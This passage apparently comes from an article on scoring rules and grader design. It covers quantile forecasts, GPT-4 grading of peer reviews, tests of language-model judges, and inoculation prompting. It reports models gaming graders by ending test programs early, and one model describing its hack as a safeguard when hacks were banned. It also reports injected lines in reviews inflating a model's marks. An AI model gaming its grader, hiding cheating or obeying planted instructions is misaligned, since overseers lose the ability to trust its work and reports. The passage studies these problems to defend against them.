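The best answers are the 0.25-quantile, the median and the 0.75-quantile. For the repair belief (1 day with probability 0.40, 2 days with 0.25 and 10 days with 0.35), they are 1, 2 and 10 days. The customer learns that a long delay is a serious possibility, and the mechanic doesn't have to mention a probability. This combines Gneiting's two routes, because each question describes its score in plain words and the score rewards a summary the requester chose in advance.

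Eyting and Schmidt compared this method with the usual one, in which people assign probabilities to fixed ranges. Their 282 participants in Frankfurt estimated five quantities, including the sum of ten dice, the number of dots on a screen and a past temperature. They then received a weak or strong hint, answered again, and decided whether to buy a bet on the quantity at a given price.

People who gave three predictions finished the first task 25 per cent faster than people who gave range probabilities, though the difference shrank with practice. They also felt less insecure. Before the hint, the two methods were about equally accurate, except on the dots, where the three predictions did worse. A strong hint improved the accuracy of the three predictions more, and significantly more for the median and the upper quartile. It also made them consistent with the betting decision 5 to 20 per cent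 more often than the range probabilities were.

The fixed ranges seem to have influenced the answers. In a separate experiment, 45 people saw the same 225 dots but different ranges. Moving the ranges up by 50 dots raised the average estimate by about 40. Asking for three predictions avoids this problem because the question contains no numbers to copy. It also requires one fewer number than asking about four ranges, which may explain some of the time saved.

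With this method, a participant can't lose more than the initial stake, so once a miss uses up the stake, a larger one costs nothing extra. If the stake is too small, participants do best by ignoring unlikely outcomes. Eyting and Schmidt suggest a stake large enough to cover a miss as wide as the range that holds the middle half of the participant's probability distribution.

### Turning text into forecasts

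A written review has no obvious mean or median. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *ElicitationGPT*, nevertheless found a way to grade one with a proper scoring rule. They worked with students' reviews of other students' homework, and used the instructor's review of the same homework as the truth:

1. GPT-4 reads all the instructor's reviews for an assignment and lists the points they raise, such as whether a step in a proof is correct.
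2. It records whether the student's review agrees with each point, disagrees or doesn't mention it.
3. The system counts how often each point holds in the instructor's reviews.
4. A proper scoring rule compares the student's review with the instructor's and treats silence as a forecast equal to that frequency.

The Brier score illustrates the idea more simply than the rule Wu and Hartline used. Suppose 20 per cent of proofs contain a faulty step. A student who says nothing has in effect forecast a 20 per cent chance of a fault, for an expected penalty of 0.16. Without reading the proof, a student who declares it correct has an expected penalty of 0.20, and one who declares it faulty has 0.80. Only a student who has read the proof can expect a lower penalty than one who says nothing.

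Wu and Hartline proved that a student who hasn't looked at the homework can't score higher than by answering "I don't know", even if GPT-4 misreads the review or follows a planted instruction. The guarantee for students who have read the homework is weaker because it requires GPT-4 to read every review correctly and assumes that a student either knows a point for certain or knows nothing about it.

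In three university classes, the most reliable version of the score ranked student reviewers much as the instructor did, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.65. Asking GPT-4 directly for a mark sometimes agreed better with the instructor, with correlations from 0.43 to 0.84, but it was easy to manipulate. When Wu and Hartline added a line to the reviews asking for a slightly higher mark, the direct marks rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt warned GPT-4 about such tricks. Each class had only 12 to 24 reviewers, so the correlations are imprecise. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) builds on this work by searching for a proper score for text that agrees better with human ratings.

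### Agreement with people is not resistance to gaming

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested more generally whether a score that agrees with people also resists inflation. They used seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, and applied three tests:

- The score should correlate with human ratings of ordinary answers.
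- It should fall when someone removes or corrupts content, for example by deleting every other sentence.
- It should not rise when someone rewrites an answer without adding information, for example by padding it or making every claim more extreme.

| Scoring method | Correlation with human ratings | Damaged answers not penalised (37 tests) | Rewrites that raised the score (30 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
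| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |
| Whole-text comparison | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Claim-by-claim comparison | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

The new claim-by-claim method splits a reference answer into separate claims and asks a language model whether the answer under test supports each one. It then does the same with a reference answer to an unrelated task and subtracts the second result from the first. A sentence such as "a mechanic should inspect the car" would support almost any reference answer about a breakdown, so the subtraction removes most of its credit.

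The method rests on a theorem about *mutual information*, which measures how much one text reveals about another. If $X$ is an answer, $Y$ the reference and $\sigma$ any rewriting that uses no new information about the task, then

$$I(\sigma(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

A score equal to the mutual information could therefore never reward such a rewrite. Real scores only estimate the mutual information, but if the estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, a rewrite can gain at most $2\varepsilon$. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 of the 30 rewriting tests as an ordinary judge but resisted manipulation when Xu and colleagues used it inside the new method, so the improvement came from the design of the score rather than a better model.

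The zeros in the last column need some caution because a method passes a rewriting test if its score shows no statistically significant rise, so a noisy or insensitive score passes more easily. Whole-text comparison also passed every rewriting test, but it failed to penalise damaged answers in 15 tests. The claim-by-claim method did well on both kinds of test, but its agreement with human ratings is modest. The rewrites were fixed in advance, and Xu and colleagues note that a model trained against the score might discover others.

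Whether a rewrite counts as gaming also depends on the instruction. One of the tests asked a language model to rephrase an answer without changing its meaning. The rephrased version deserves no extra credit if the original instruction asked only for information, but better wording is part of the task if it asked for a clear explanation.

### Changing the instruction to fit the grader

When developers know that a training grader has loopholes but can't find them all, they can change the instruction so that exploiting the grader no longer counts as disobedience. In this method, which Wichers and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inoculation Prompting*, developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leave it out when people use the model. For example, they might ask for code that passes only the supplied test. They hope the model learns to do this only when asked.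 Wichers and colleagues expect a prompt to work better the more strongly it elicits the behaviour before training, which gives developers a way to choose between prompts.

Anthropic used this method in its 2025 experiments, where giving a model permission to cheat reduced its other misconduct. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that the company has since used it in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

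In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) borrowed the wording of Anthropic's prompts for a different experiment. They trained four small open models on hard programming problems with a grader that the models could exploit, for instance by ending the test program before it checked anything. Every prompt described the tricks, but the five versions differed in how acceptable they made the tricks sound. A stricter grader, not used in training, checked whether the programs worked.

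All four models learned to cheat under all five prompts, and almost none of their programs solved the problem. Forbidding the tricks delayed cheating and reduced it slightly. The prompts had a much larger effect on whether the models' written reasoning disclosed the cheating. The table shows how often the reasoning openly described the trick when the program used one.

| Attitude in the prompt | Qwen 14B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B |
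|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please use the tricks | 98% | 99% | 91% | 99% |
| Passing the grader is the only goal | 99% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Neutral | 2% | 98% | 20% | 100% |
| Do not use them | 1% | 0% | 4% | 89% |
| Only dangerously misaligned AIs use them | 1% | 2% | 59% | 90% |

When reward hacking was banned, the smaller Qwen model often described its hack as a safeguard against reward hacking, although it could still identify the same trick as a hack in a multiple-choice test. Banning hacks that the reward still favors can therefore make cheating harder to detect. Hu and colleagues did not test whether permitting hacks also limits other misconduct, so their experiment doesn't confirm Anthropic's result.

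If permission does limit the spread, the most likely reason, though unproven, is that training then reinforces only the trick and not disobedience as well.

But changing the instruction doesn't correct the score. Suppose a grader accepts only exact matches, and the developer changes the training instruction from "report the expected repair time" to "report the most likely repair time". A model that answers "1" now follows its instruction. But when a customer later asks for the expected time, the model has never been rewarded for answering 4.4. Inoculation can keep a model from learning to ignore requests, but it can't teach a skill that the grader never rewarded. Hu and colleagues' models were open about their tricks when they had permission, but they still couldn't solve the problems.

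Prompts can also bring the unwanted behaviour back after inoculation. A separate 2025 paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, describes models trained on insecure code under a prompt calling them malicious. They behaved well by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back, and even prompts about writing secure code brought back some of it. Africa and Holmes replaced the English prompt with an invented token and deleted it after training so that users could not type it. On several tasks involving harmful advice or odd preferences, the original English prompt produced misaligned answers at most 8 per cent of the time with this method, compared with 12 to 32 per cent after ordinary inoculation with added clean examples. The new method failed for flattery and harassment, and an attacker with access to the model's weights could still recover some of the behaviour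 in two of the three models. Africa and Holmes also note that inoculation gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

### A checking procedure

A developer can look for a mismatch before training begins. Suppose a garage asks a model for the median repair time and grades it by absolute error, but caps each error at 3 days so that one extreme delay can't dominate the average.

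1. Write down the task precisely enough that two people with the same belief would give the same answer. For the repair belief, the median is 2 days.
2. Derive the best-scoring answer for several beliefs, including lopsided ones. With the cap, the expected penalty is 1.45 for answering 2 days and 1.30 for answering 1 day, so the best-scoring answer is 1.
3. Compare the two answers and change the score or the request if they differ. Eyting and Schmidt's rule of thumb suggests a cap of 9 days, since the middle half of this belief runs from 1 to 10. The expected penalties become 3.20 for 2 days and 3.40 for 1 day, and the median is again the best answer.
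4. Write answers designed to exploit any remaining gap, and grade them alongside honest ones. A forecaster who always gives the same low number, for example, should not beat one who uses the evidence.

For free text, the developer usually can't calculate the best-scoring answer, but they can go through everything that earns marks and ask how an answer could earn them without helping the requester. They can then grade test answers, such as a padded version of a good answer, a version with half its content missing and a confident falsehood. If any of these scores at least as well as the good answer, the grader needs a penalty for errors, an extra criterion or a different kind of score.

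If an agent can run programs, the list of possible answers must also include actions, such as editing the tests or searching for the answer key. The developer should repeat the last step during training with new examples of the model's highest-scoring work, because the model may have found an exploit that nobody listed.
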